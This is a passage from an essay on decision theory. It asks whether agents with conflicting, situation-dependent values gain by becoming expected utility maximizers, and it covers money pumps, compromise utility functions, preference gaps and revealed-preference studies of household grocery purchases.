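Bales compares drawbacks and benefits in general. DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, asks readers whether they would take a pill that turned them into an expected utility maximizer. DragonGod would refuse, and thinks most intelligent agents would too.

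The argument depends on a view about what values are. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (DragonGod, 2023) draws on shard theory, which Quintin Pope and TurnTrout developed to explain how learning systems acquire values. In this theory, a value is a learned influence on decisions that is stronger in some situations than in others. For example, someone may be fiercely competitive at a chess tournament and hardly competitive when playing with a small child. On this view, the person has no single exchange rate between winning and kindness that applies in every situation.

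From here the argument is short:

1. Learning and evolution give intelligent agents many values whose strength depends on the situation.
2. An agent like this would lose most of what it values if it adopted a single fixed goal.
3. It would therefore refuse to do so, even if it could.

DragonGod also appeals to evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but the animals it produced care about more than that. They have fear, playfulness, friendship and love, which humans and other mammals seem to value for their own sake. DragonGod asks why evolution didn't produce animals with a single goal if having one works so much better. One reply was that evolution hasn't had time, and that the quickest route from animals to such an agent is for humans to build one. Even if that's true, it doesn't show that humans would gain by becoming like that agent.

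The second step of the argument is less secure than it looks, because it depends on what is in the pill. Values that vary with the situation need not be inconsistent. Grace's AI values red balls more on Tuesdays, and a utility function can represent this by assigning a higher number to a red ball on a Tuesday. It could also assign different numbers to beating a rival and beating a child. In reply to a critic, DragonGod specified that the pill would give the agent "a simple unitary utility function". Taking that pill would be consolidation, and refusing it seems sensible, but it doesn't follow that the agent should refuse a pill containing a detailed compromise between its values.

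DragonGod would answer that no fixed utility function over states, however detailed, describes a human being. A function over whole histories could describe anyone, but only as trivially as one describes the twitching creature. This reply seems too strong. Many functions fall between one with a single simple goal and one that merely lists everything a person ever does, and the competitive chess player might be happy with one of those.

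### When some of the parts cooperate

Several people challenged the conclusion that such an agent would stay as it is. One imagined a mind with many parts, some of which cooperate while others get in each other's way. The cooperating parts would achieve their purpose more efficiently than the others could obstruct it, so a small group of them might gradually win over the rest. DragonGod replied that the parts have no fixed weights, even within a cooperating group, because each part's influence changes with the situation.

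In the discussion *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, Pope describes how the other parts might defend themselves. Suppose a person with ordinary moral values has to choose a charity and finds that "don't steal" and "be nice" are little help. She considers classical utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much happiness as possible. It helps her choose, but it also applies to how she treats her family and friends, so she looks for cases where it conflicts with her older values. Each time she finds one, she can modify the new principle, limit it to choices like the one between charities, or reject it.

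Pope expects most learning systems with values to do something like this. If he is right, a newly acquired goal would have difficulty taking over, provided the system recognizes the threat to its older values while they can still influence what it does. Even if the cooperating parts did win, the loss to the other values would count against consolidation, as the werewolf's loss did.

### Many small pills

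The same critic also asked whether DragonGod would take a pill that made him slightly more consistent, or one that made him slightly less. DragonGod refused both, but would take pills that changed particular values, such as a strong urge that interfered with more important projects. The critic pointed out that changing such an urge would make DragonGod more consistent. If most of the attractive pills have that effect, where would someone end up after taking many of them?

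A series of small changes can lead an agent to an outcome it would have refused to reach in one step. Imagine a woman who cares equally about music, friends and work, and who has two pills. The first removes her interest in music for its own sake, although she still plays at her friends' parties. The second removes her interest in her friends. The table shows how much she would get of music, friends and work.

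| | Music | Friends | Work | Total by her original values | Total by friends and work only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pill | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| After the first pill | 20 | 38 | 38 | 96 | 76 |
| After both pills | 0 | 10 | 70 | 80 | 80 |

At first she cares about all three, so the first pill looks like an improvement, from 90 to 96. She then cares only about friends and work, so the second pill does too, from 76 to 80. But by her original values she has gone from 90 to 80, because the second pill ends the parties and by then she no longer cares about the music she will miss.

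If she foresaw this, she would refuse the first pill, or take it only if she could make sure she never took the second. The critic's question is therefore a good reason to doubt that agents will stay as they are, but it doesn't show that they gain by changing. Each pill appeals to the person who takes it, just as each swap appealed to the diner with the pizza.

A series of changes need not go wrong like this. If the first pill cured an urge she already wanted to be rid of and left her other values alone, she could stop there and be clearly better off. One person who replied to *Contra "Strong Coherence"* expected agents to do roughly that. The agents would resolve the conflicts they noticed among the things they cared about most, but would not want to become utility maximizers in everything, because that would conflict with their existing preferences.

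### A guarantee that nothing will be lost

In a related discussion, someone asked whether you would turn yourself into a superintelligent expected utility maximizer with no guarantee that it would share your values. The obvious answer is no, and an AI with conflicting values would face the same question. Another participant objected that this made refusal too easy, and asked whether you would still refuse if you had every guarantee you wanted, as much time as you needed to get the design right, and the option of building the optimizer as a separate machine instead of becoming it.

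If the optimizer would look after your friendships, your work and everything else you care about, it is hard to see why you would refuse the pill. The retained share is close to 1, and you also avoid the losses from inconsistency. This suggests that people refuse because they expect to lose most of their values, not because they object to being consistent. But an optimizer that preserves all your values has something much more like a compromise utility function than the single goal of a consolidated successor, so being willing to build it is no argument for adopting a single goal.

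The guarantee may also be impossible to get. If DragonGod is right that no fixed function captures a person's values, no designer could write one down. Even if such a function exists, the designer has to check that the machine follows it, which is the difficulty Salib raised about improved successors.

A critic of *Contra "Strong Coherence"* pointed out that building a separate optimizer avoids one part of DragonGod's argument, since an agent that would never change its own values might still build a machine with a single goal. DragonGod replied that we don't know how to design a capable utility maximizer. We only know how to produce capable systems through training, which tends to give them changeable values. The critic thought this might be true now and false in five years, because a designer could always add a procedure that evaluates the system's plans against a fixed goal. The critic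 also called doing so "a very bad idea for most goals". An agent might build such a machine by mistake or under pressure, but the machine's goal matters just as much by the agent's own values as if the agent had adopted it.

DragonGod and Pope disagree about how much an imperfect copy would lose. DragonGod relies on the common view that human values are complex and fragile, so a future shaped by slightly wrong values might contain almost nothing worth having. Pope thinks they are much less fragile. He compares two agents' values to overlapping distributions and argues that a partial overlap can still produce a good deal of what each agent wants. His argument is much more encouraging for someone whose successor has most of their values in roughly the right proportions than for someone whose successor has only one of them.

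### Rawls on dominant ends

People have been tempted to organize their lives around a single goal for reasons unrelated to money pumps. In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) discusses the dominant end, a final aim to which a person subordinates all others. A dominant end is appealing because it seems to offer a way to settle every choice. A student torn between music and medicine may have no common measure for the two careers, but if pleasure is her dominant end, she only has to ask which career would give her more of it.

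Rawls accepts that subordinating all our aims to one doesn't strictly violate the principles of rational choice. These principles require us, for example, to choose effective means to our ends and to prefer a plan that achieves more of our aims to one that achieves fewer, but they don't specify how many ends we should have. He still thinks that subordinating them all to one would seem irrational or even mad, because our aims are of many different kinds, and a person who made herself serve only one of them for the sake of having a system would have damaged herself.

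This argument appeals to how such a life strikes us, and a religious devotee might disagree. But Rawls also points out that a dominant end is usually something we can never finish achieving, which helps to explain the reaction. A saint who lives only for the glory of God can always do more for it, and someone who lives for pleasure can always seek more. The person must therefore keep pursuing the dominant end, and their other aims get attention only when they serve it or break a tie between options that serve it equally well.

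Rawls doesn't think we need a method for settling every choice. If the student thinks carefully, becomes a doctor and finds her life worthwhile, we have no grounds for saying she should have become a musician. Being undecided between two good careers does not have to leave her worse off. It would if she kept changing her mind, paying for a year of medical school and then a year at a conservatory without finishing either. But she could avoid this by choosing one career and sticking to it, while still caring about the other.

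An agent might also want to be consistent for its own sake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why people who don't believe in objective moral facts should make their moral views systematic rather than do whatever seems right in each case. He is dissatisfied with the answer that they simply prefer to be consistent, and with the answer that they will avoid money pumps. If an agent does like consistency, its present values give it a reason to consolidate, but it would have to like consistency a great deal to give up nearly everything else for it.

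An agent can give one aim priority without giving up the others. In Rawls's theory, the principles of justice take precedence over people's private goals, and he considers the objection that this makes justice a dominant end. He replies that the principles set more or less definite aims and limits, so once a society has just institutions, its members are free to pursue their own good within them. A dominant end would not leave them this freedom, because there is always more of it to pursue.

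## The case that an agent can avoid both losses

An agent with conflicting preferences might be able to end the waste they cause and still value nearly everything it valued before, much as Rawls's citizens put justice first and still pursue their own aims. It could give each of its values a fixed weight, or keep its preferences and change its policy for acting on them.

### A fixed price for red balls

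Grace's creature would trade anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one. Suppose it will sell a red ball for 10 blue ones and buy one for 15, and that it starts with one red ball and 50 blue ones. A dealer buys the red ball for 10 and sells it back for 15. The creature has its red ball again, but only 45 blue ones. It loses 5 more each round, and after 10 rounds it has the red ball and no blue ones.

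If the creature settles on a rate of exactly 12 blue balls per red ball, as Grace expects, it will sell a red ball for no less than 12 and buy one for no more than 12. Selling a red ball and buying it back can then never leave it with fewer blue balls, and it still wants both colours. The change does involve a small sacrifice, because when the creature sells a red ball for 12, it gets 3 less than it would once have paid for one, and when it buys one for 12, it pays 2 more than it would once have sold one for. But a dealer can't impose these losses repeatedly with the same ball.

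The creature now has a compromise utility function, in which a red ball counts as 12 and a blue one as 1. The creature still values both colors, but it could end up with balls of only one. If a dealer offers 13 blue balls for every red one, it will trade away all its red balls, because each counts as 12 no matter how few it has left.

Diminishing returns make a compromise more even. Suppose an agent divides 100 hours between work and friends, and the value of each grows with the square root of the hours spent on it. If work has twice the weight of friends, the agent maximizes

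2√x + √(100 − x)

where x is the number of hours at work. The maximum is at x = 80. Friends get only 20 hours, but those hours produce 45% of the value that all 100 would have.

### Why parts that bargain end up with fixed weights

Any rate from 10 to 15 would stop the dealer, so avoiding the money pump doesn't require the creature to choose 12 in particular. Bargaining between an agent's values could set the weights, and there is a mathematical reason to expect the resulting weights to be fixed.

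For example, a woman's wish to do well at work might conflict with her wish to see her friends. The table shows how well four policies serve each wish, where 10 is the best she could do for that wish.

| Policy | Work | Friends | Average with equal weights | Average with 80% of the weight on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work every evening | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| See friends every evening | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
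| Plan the week and do both | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Keep changing her mind | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would serve one wish better without serving another worse. The first three policies in the table are Pareto-optimal, but changing her mind is not, because planning serves both wishes better.

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies to a machine that acts for several people. Suppose that each person maximizes expected utility and that they all agree on how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome. Then every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities (w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ for two people), and the weights stay the same from one decision to the next.

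We can show the proof on a graph by plotting each policy as a point, with its value for work on the horizontal axis and its value for friends on the vertical axis. The woman can also choose between policies at random, which adds all the points between them, so the points fill a shape without dents. The Pareto-optimal policies lie along its upper right edge. At any point on that edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of the line gives the weights. In the example, planning is best when work has between 30% and 70% of the weight, and no weights make changing her mind the best policy.

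An agent who varied the weights she gives to work and friendship between decisions would waste some of what she values. Suppose that on Monday she gives up 3 units of work for 1 unit of friendship, and on Tuesday she gives up 1 unit of friendship for 1 unit of work. She has then lost 2 units of work and gained no friendship.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Working every evening is also Pareto-optimal, so the theorem permits consolidation. But if a bargain must give each wish at least the 4 it gets now, it would probably exclude working every evening, which gives one wish 0. As with the werewolf, this assumes that the agreement will be kept.

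Pope expects something like this bargaining in people and in learning machines. He describes value reflection as a negotiation for better tradeoffs among the values an agent already holds. If the agent's parts are intelligent and rational enough, he thinks they should agree on a Pareto-optimal policy, and the whole system would then act as though it had a utility function. This is a significant concession, because Pope doubts that learning systems have fixed goals. But Harsanyi's theorem supports his prediction only if each part has consistent preferences and all the parts share the same beliefs.

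### When the parts believe different things

Critch and Russell show what changes when beliefs differ. Suppose Bob and a friend own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Bob is 90% sure it will be green and his friend is 90% sure it will be red.

If the robot splits the cake, Bob and his friend each get 20. But they could agree that Bob gets all of it if it is green and his friend gets all of it if it is red. Each is 90% confident that the cake is the color that favors him, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet and prefers it to the split.

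A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this agreement. If Bob's utility has weight w and his friend's has weight 1 − w, giving Bob the whole cake counts as 30w and splitting it counts as 20. So the robot gives Bob everything only if w is at least two thirds, and with that weight it never gives his friend everything. To honour the bet, it has to change the weights when it sees the cake.

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that the party had assigned to what the robot has since observed. If the weights start out equal and the cake is green, the new ratio is 0.9 to 0.1 in Bob's favor, so he gets the cake.

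Over time, this can turn a compromise into something close to a single goal. Suppose Bob and his friend share a series of cakes whose colours they both consider independent. After three green cakes, the ratio of their weights is 0.729 to 0.001, so Bob has more than 99.8% of the total. His friend accepted these terms in advance, but now has a strong reason to abandon them. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts depend on the parties' willingness to uphold them after the bets are settled.

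The parts of a single agent usually have the same evidence, so they often share beliefs, in which case the weights don't change. The result matters more when a value comes with its own belief. For example, someone's wish to open a restaurant may come with a conviction that it will succeed, which their more cautious side doesn't share.

### What a compromise leaves out

A compromise must give up at least one preference in every circle, as the successor of Bales's AI does. Of the six ways to rank the diner's toppings, three keep two of his preferences and three keep only one.

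We can also measure how much the diner has to change his preferences. Suppose he would pay 3 cents to replace mushroom with pineapple, 4 cents to replace pineapple with onion, and 2 cents to replace onion with mushroom. A waiter who knew this could take 9 cents from him per circuit. Under any utility function, the gains and losses around a circle add up to zero, so the diner has to remove a total of 9 cents from these preferences. He could take it all from the weakest one, and would then prefer onion to mushroom by 7 cents instead of preferring mushroom to onion by 2. Or he could take 3 cents from each, which would leave him slightly preferring onion and indifferent between the other two. Either way, the more the waiter could take from him, the more he has to change his preferences to prevent it.

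A compromise utility function also can't keep weights that vary with the circumstances of a choice, unless the agent cares about the circumstances themselves, as Grace's AI cares about Tuesdays. Consider someone who buys a concert ticket for $60 while her friends are on the phone, then sells it for $20 after looking at her bank statement. She is $40 poorer and has no ticket. With a compromise function, she would value the ticket the same both times.

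Whether she would lose anything by adopting a single price depends on why her valuation changed. If the phone call made her forget how little money she had, a single price would correct a mistake. But she may think that friends should matter more to her when they are asking for her company, which would fit DragonGod's view of values. A single price would then make her either less generous or less careful with money than she wants to be. She might do better to keep her values as they are and resolve not to resell tickets in a hurry.

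### Refusing the trade that completes the circle

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wrote *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a more general policy. If an agent has turned down some option, it never later chooses anything that it likes less than that option. Thornley designed this rule for agents with gaps in their preferences, but it also stops the original pizza pump:

1. The diner pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple. He has now turned down the mushroom slice.
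2. The waiter offers him onion. He likes onion less than mushroom, so under the rule he refuses.

He pays a penny and ends up with the pineapple slice he wanted. The rule would also keep the driver in San Francisco. He left Palo Alto to get there, and he likes Berkeley less than Palo Alto, so he wouldn't drive on to Berkeley.

When the diner follows his rule and refuses the onion, he acts against his preference for onion over pineapple, but only because he has given up the mushroom. If he came back tomorrow and the waiter had only onion and pineapple, he would still choose onion. A compromise would permanently override one of his preferences, so a policy can preserve more of an agent's preferences than a compromise does.

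But with circular preferences, the rule can exclude every option. Suppose the waiter now offers to swap the pineapple for mushroom. The diner can't accept, because he would have his original slice and a penny less. He can't keep the pineapple either, because he has turned down onion, which he likes better. When the rule excludes everything, he needs another way to choose, such as keeping what he has.

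He also has to remember what he turned down. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the standard money pump depends on an agent that treats each trade as the last and ignores the rest of the sequence. The objection is fair for the diner, who only has to remember one meal, but it has less force for an agent that makes thousands of trades a day, or whose parts don't know what the others have agreed to.

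### Looking ahead and sticking to a plan

Foresight without such a rule doesn't solve the problem. In Gustafsson's version of the pizza pump, the diner foresees the trades he would make and pays the waiter a penny in advance to prevent them. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) gave an earlier pump against agents who look ahead, but it relied on the questionable assumption that the agent would expect to act rationally even in situations he could reach only by acting irrationally.

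*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this problem with a pump in which every choice the agent's reasoning recommends also ends the trading. Gustafsson's waiter example meets this condition, because the trading ends if the diner pays the penny, takes the onion or takes the pineapple. The argument then only requires the diner to trust himself in situations he could reach by acting rationally.

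The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a different response in 1990, called resolute choice. A resolute agent chooses a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, even if a later step goes against its preferences at the time. The diner could plan to refuse all three offers and keep both his slice and his penny. But to follow the plan, he has to refuse the pineapple when the waiter offers it, even though he prefers it to mushroom.

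Thornley's rule has the same effect if the diner knows that he will follow it. If he declines to pay the penny, he can't then take the onion, because he likes it less than the mushroom slice minus a penny, which he has just turned down. Once he has refused the onion, he can't take the pineapple, because he likes it less than the onion. He will therefore keep the mushroom without paying, and since he can foresee this, he has no reason to pay.

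Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but he argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to be resolute. He thinks we should judge the rationality of each action separately, not as part of a whole plan. Gustafsson also rejects resolute choice as a defense, in the chapter "Against Resolute Choice" of *Money-Pump Arguments*. His money pumps generally need an agent that considers only the options still ahead and ignores those it has passed up. Such an agent would see no reason to refuse a free slice that it prefers.

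For an agent comparing its losses, whether it can stick to a plan matters more than whether rationality requires it to. An agent that can rewrite itself to pursue a single goal can presumably also commit itself to a plan about pizza. If it can, the threat of money pumps gives it little reason to adopt a single goal.

Resolute choice has its own drawbacks. An agent can't plan for circumstances it hasn't thought of, and it may do badly if it sticks to the plan when they arise. The agent also needs its later selves to cooperate, and human-Alice can't count on the werewolf to do so.

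### Gaps instead of circles

The creature with the red ball could also stop the dealer by reversing its prices, so that it buys red balls only for 10 or less and sells them only for 15 or more. It would then not trade at prices in between, and it would never have to decide exactly what a red ball is worth.

Such an agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which is different from indifference. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one pot makes you prefer it. But if you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, you may still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. A preferential gap violates completeness, so no utility function represents your preferences.

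Gaps appear to allow a money pump too. Someone with the egg and a dollar might swap both for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. She has lost a dollar, although she didn't prefer what she gave up in either swap. But her preferences don't require either trade, and under Thornley's rule she would refuse the second, because she has already turned down the egg with a dollar, which is better than the egg alone. Unlike the diner, she can refuse without acting against any preference, because she never preferred the egg to the album.

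Thornley proves that this holds more generally if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming, and looks ahead. Suppose the agent gives up A and must then choose between B and C. It would have given up A only if at least one of the two was no worse than A. If B is worse than A, the rule excludes it and the agent has to take C. That would be a problem only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the agent would have kept A. The diner's preferences aren't transitive, so the proof doesn't cover him.

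Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity in *Money-Pump Arguments* all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If an agent can safely keep gaps in its preferences, those arguments don't apply to it. They are just as strong as before for the diner, who has a preference between every pair of toppings.

### Would an agent fill in its own gaps?

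Even if gaps don't lead to certain losses, they may lead an agent to miss gains. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine sharing a pizza whose topping they can change only if both of them agree. They value three of the toppings as follows:

| Topping | Value to Wentworth | Value to Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But Wentworth vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. So the pair has a gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings, and they may never get from mushroom to pepperoni.

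Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each agrees to give up his veto with a certain probability, chosen so that the chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same. Suppose they would end up with each of the three toppings 30% of the time without the contract. If the contract moves 10 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, they will end up with mushroom 20% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%, which leaves both of them better off.

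Wentworth and Lorell argue that as long as gaps of this kind remain, the parties can gain from another contract. The process ends when they act on a single utility function. They think an individual with such gaps likewise has a reason to commit to more complete preferences. If they are right, the individual ends up with something like a compromise utility function. This is very different from consolidation, because each part of the individual agrees only to contracts from which it expects to gain.

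They present the argument as a sketch and point out several weaknesses. The parties may not agree on the probabilities unless they expect the same offers. If they disagree, they might be able to add bets or insurance to the contract, as Bob and his friend did with the cake. The parties also ignore the future whenever they trade, yet sign a contract entirely for its sake.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) replies that an agent can avoid these losses and still keep the gaps in its preferences. It should compare whole plans instead of single trades, rule out any plan that is worse than another, and choose freely among the rest. When it reconsiders later, it should also avoid any plan worse than one that was available earlier. He proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

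An agent with the pair's preferences would do well under this rule. If it has mushroom and knows that it can change to anchovy and then to pepperoni, it will rule out staying with mushroom. It can end up with either anchovy or pepperoni without having to decide which is better.

Wentworth objected that the agent fills the gaps in its preferences as soon as it chooses a plan, because from then on it acts as if they were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it doesn't follow that it prefers hay, since it might go for the water if we gave it the same choice again.

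Harsanyi's theorem gives Wentworth's objection some support. If the agent can mix plans at random and its parts have the same beliefs, any plan that can't be improved for all of them maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. Within a single plan, the agent therefore acts as if its weights were fixed. It can safely use different weights later only for choices it didn't foresee. Choices it foresaw belong to the same plan, so changing the weights for them would waste something, as it did for the woman who valued her friends differently on Monday and Tuesday.

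Petersen also considers choices that the agent didn't foresee. If these involve no new options, the agent's gaps stay the same. New options can close some gaps, but he proves that they can't always close all of them. Suppose the agent's options fall into groups, such as foods and drinks, and it can compare options within a group but not between groups. However many new choices it faces, there will still be a set of options, with at least one from each group, among which it can choose freely.

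The dispute partly depends on what a gap in an agent's preferences is. If the gap exists because two parts of the agent keep vetoing each other's proposals, those parts are missing gains that a contract could secure. But an agent may also have a gap because it has never ranked two things, and then no part of it is blocking another. Petersen distinguishes a single agent with incomplete preferences from a committee of agents with complete ones.

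Thornley has a practical reason to want preference gaps to last. He proposes building AI systems that have no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, so that they don't use resources to prevent or cause their own shutdown. If such a system had a reason to form a preference between the two, the proposal could fail.

Gambles pose a further problem for an agent with gaps. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box now holds either the egg and a dollar, with the album in the right box, or the album and a dollar, with the egg in the right box. The agent has no preference in either case, so it might conclude that it can take the right box.

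Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent should prefer the left box because it offers the same chances of better prizes. Either box gives the agent an even chance of the egg or the album, but only the left one comes with a dollar. The agent can follow this principle and take the dollar without deciding whether it prefers the egg or the album.

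## What inconsistency has cost people and AI systems

Committing to a plan or settling on fixed prices takes some effort, so an agent has reason to do it only if its conflicting preferences cause it losses in practice. The examples of the pizza diner and the dean's candidate can't show whether they do, because the losses in them are invented and could be any size. Economists have looked for real losses by studying supermarket records, running experiments with small sums of money, and trading against people whose preferences conflict.

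It is hard to tell which losses inconsistency caused. We have to set aside losses due to false beliefs, persuasion or poor bargaining, because becoming consistent would not have prevented them. Bales makes a similar distinction between money pumps and other mistreatment.

### Finding a money pump in a shopping record

Nobody can see a shopper's preferences, but purchases give some evidence of them. If a household buys one basket of groceries when another would have been cheaper, it presumably prefers the one it bought. Economists call this a revealed preference. Suppose a household buys coffee and tea in two different months:

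| | Coffee, per pack | Tea, per pack | What the household buys | What it pays | Cost of the other month's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $6 | $4 | 10 coffee, 5 tea | $80 | $70 |
| April | $4 | $6 | 5 coffee, 10 tea | $80 | $70 |

In March the household bought the March basket when the April basket would have cost $10 less, so it seems to prefer the March basket. But in April it bought the April basket when the March basket would have cost $10 less, which suggests the opposite preference. No single utility function fits both purchases.

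Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measured this kind of conflict in money. They imagine a trader who buys the April basket at March prices and the March basket at April prices, for $70 each, and sells each to the household for the $80 it was willing to pay. The money pump index is his $20 profit as a percentage of the $160 the household spent, which is 12.5%.

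In general, if the household buys basket x at prices p and basket x′ at prices p′, the trader's profit is

p · (x − x′) + p′ · (x′ − x)

where p · x is the cost of basket x at prices p. For a circle of three or more baskets, we add up the same kind of difference at each step. A household's record contains such a circle if it violates the generalized axiom of revealed preference, the standard test of whether some utility function could explain a set of purchases.

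Echenique and colleagues stress that the trader is fictional, and they take no position on whether real traders drive inconsistent people out of markets. But the household loses the $20 even without a trader, because it could have had the same coffee and tea for $140 by buying each basket in the other month. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) defends the amount that could be pumped from a consumer as a useful measure of how far they depart from maximizing utility. The possible saving gives this measure a meaning even when nobody is trading against the consumer.

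However, the saving is real only if the household doesn't mind which basket it gets in which month. If the household chose its April basket because a tea-drinking aunt was staying, it lost nothing.

### What 494 households could have lost

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to checkout-scanner records of food purchases at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city from June 1991 to June 1993. The data cover 494 households and about 103,000 transactions. The researchers grouped each household's purchases into 26 four-week periods, partly so that stocking up one week and buying nothing the next wouldn't look like a change of mind.

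Of the 494 households, 396 violated the axiom at least once. The typical violation was small, with an index of about 6%. The average household spent $213 a month on food, so 6% comes to about $12.80 for each month involved.

The index covers only the months that form a circle, so a value of 6% doesn't mean these households could have saved 6% on all their food. Among the households with violations, the median number of conflicting pairs of months was two, out of 325 possible pairs. At 6%, one conflicting pair is worth about $26, and two are worth about $51 if they involve different months. The typical inconsistent household spent roughly $5,500 on food over two years, so by this rough calculation it could have saved about 1%.

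The index also counts only one pass through each cycle. The dean could keep offering the same three contracts, and a trader could likewise offer the household the same two baskets every month. The records don't show how long the household would have kept trading with him.

Averages could hide large losses, so it is useful to know each household's worst circle. Averaging over all circles is a huge task, because 26 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ of them, and Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four periods. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: a Comment* (Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, 2013), a published reply, showed that the average and median are hard to compute for any large set of purchases, but that the most and least severe violations are easy to find.

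One of the comment's authors, Smeulders (2015), in *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour*, gives the results for the same 396 households:

| Share of spending a trader could take, in the periods involved | Mildest circle | Worst circle |
|---|---|---|
| Average household | 3.4% | 9.4% |
| Median household | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| A quarter of households are above | 4.3% | 12.7% |
| Highest household | 27.8% | 40.1% |

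A trader would choose the worst circle, so the right-hand column is a better guide to how much a trader could take. That amount is still modest for most households, but one in four could have lost more than an eighth of what it spent in those periods.

Smeulders found the worst circles for all the households in only a few seconds. This weakens one reason to think money pumps are rare, which is that a trader first has to discover the conflict. Anyone with a full record of someone's purchases can discover it almost at once. The trader still has to sell the person groceries at the right prices, which is probably much harder than the calculation.

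### Did the households have inconsistent preferences?

Purchase records may look inconsistent even when the shopper's preferences are consistent. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but shoppers paid a different price in 14% of purchases, mostly because they had coupons. If a coupon brought the price of the March coffee in the example down to $4, the household made no mistake.

They therefore tested whether errors of this size could account for the violations. Given how much coupon discounts varied, they could not rule out error as the explanation for any of the violations. Even when they assumed errors only a fifth as large, just about 5% of the violations looked too big to be accidents. Their test tends to miss real violations, so this doesn't prove that the households were consistent, but the data are compatible with an inconsistency loss of zero as well as one of 1%.

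As a separate check, Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their spending among products at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 violated the axiom, while real households violated it about a hundred times as often. A shopper who spends a random share of her budget on coffee tends to get more of it when it is cheap, and that pattern makes violations less likely. The comparison shows that a household can pass the test without choosing carefully. It also suggests that the real violations have some cause other than pure carelessness.

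One possible cause is changing tastes. If a household acted on one utility function in summer and another in winter, a trader could profit from the difference, just as Alice's trading partners gained when she changed her mind about oranges. Echenique and colleagues looked for this in ice cream purchases, since people mostly want ice cream in summer. The average index was 1.5% for summer compared with winter and 2.2% for winter compared with spring, so the season didn't seem to matter. They add that shops often lower prices when demand peaks, which could hide a change in taste.

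Households may also look inconsistent because they have several members. Smeulders devotes later chapters to models in which each member has separate preferences and they bargain over what to buy. Such a household can look inconsistent even when every member is consistent, like the company board whose votes form a cycle. If this were the main cause, larger households should have more severe conflicts among their choices, but smaller households did. This doesn't support the explanation, though it doesn't rule it out either, since a couple can disagree as much as a family of six.

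Poorer households also had more severe violations. Echenique and colleagues report the same for older and less educated households, though those differences were not statistically significant.

### Twenty-five choices with known prices

An experiment can remove some of these doubts, because the experimenter sets the prices and the subject makes all the choices in one sitting. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) reports an online experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands.

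In each of 25 rounds, subjects divided points between two accounts, at an exchange rate that changed every round. The computer then picked one account at random, with equal chances, and the subject earned the points in it. At the end, each subject was paid for one of the 25 rounds, at a quarter of a euro per point.

Suppose that in one round a subject could put up to 100 points in the left account, up to 50 in the right, or any proportional mixture, and chose 20 left and 40 right. In another round the limits were reversed, and she chose 40 left and 20 right. These choices conflict because each time she rejected the other division, which would have used only 80% of her budget. If we shrink both budgets by more than a fifth, she could not have chosen the other division in either round, and the conflict disappears. Her consistency score is therefore 0.8, and a subject with no conflicts would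 score 1.

The average score was 0.881, so removing a typical subject's conflicts meant shrinking the budgets by about 12%. Nobody could earn more than 25 euros, so even if we count the whole 12% as waste, the loss is at most 3 euros. Older subjects scored about 5 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people with low incomes scored about 3 points lower than those with high incomes. Choi and colleagues had earlier given a similar 50-round test to 93 students and staff at Berkeley, who averaged 0.954.

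By the same kind of score, the American shoppers fell short of full consistency by only 2% to 3%. The Dutch adults' shortfall was about five times as large, probably at least partly because their experiment was designed to reveal conflicts. It used budgets that cross each other and prices that change a great deal, both of which are rare in a supermarket.

The consistency score can also differ from the money pump index on the same choices. A waiter could take all 9 cents from the diner who would pay 3, 4 and 2 cents for his three swaps. The money pump index also adds up the whole circle, so it is closer to what a trader could take. The consistency score depends on the weakest preference, the 2-cent one, so it is closer to how small a mistake could have produced the circle.

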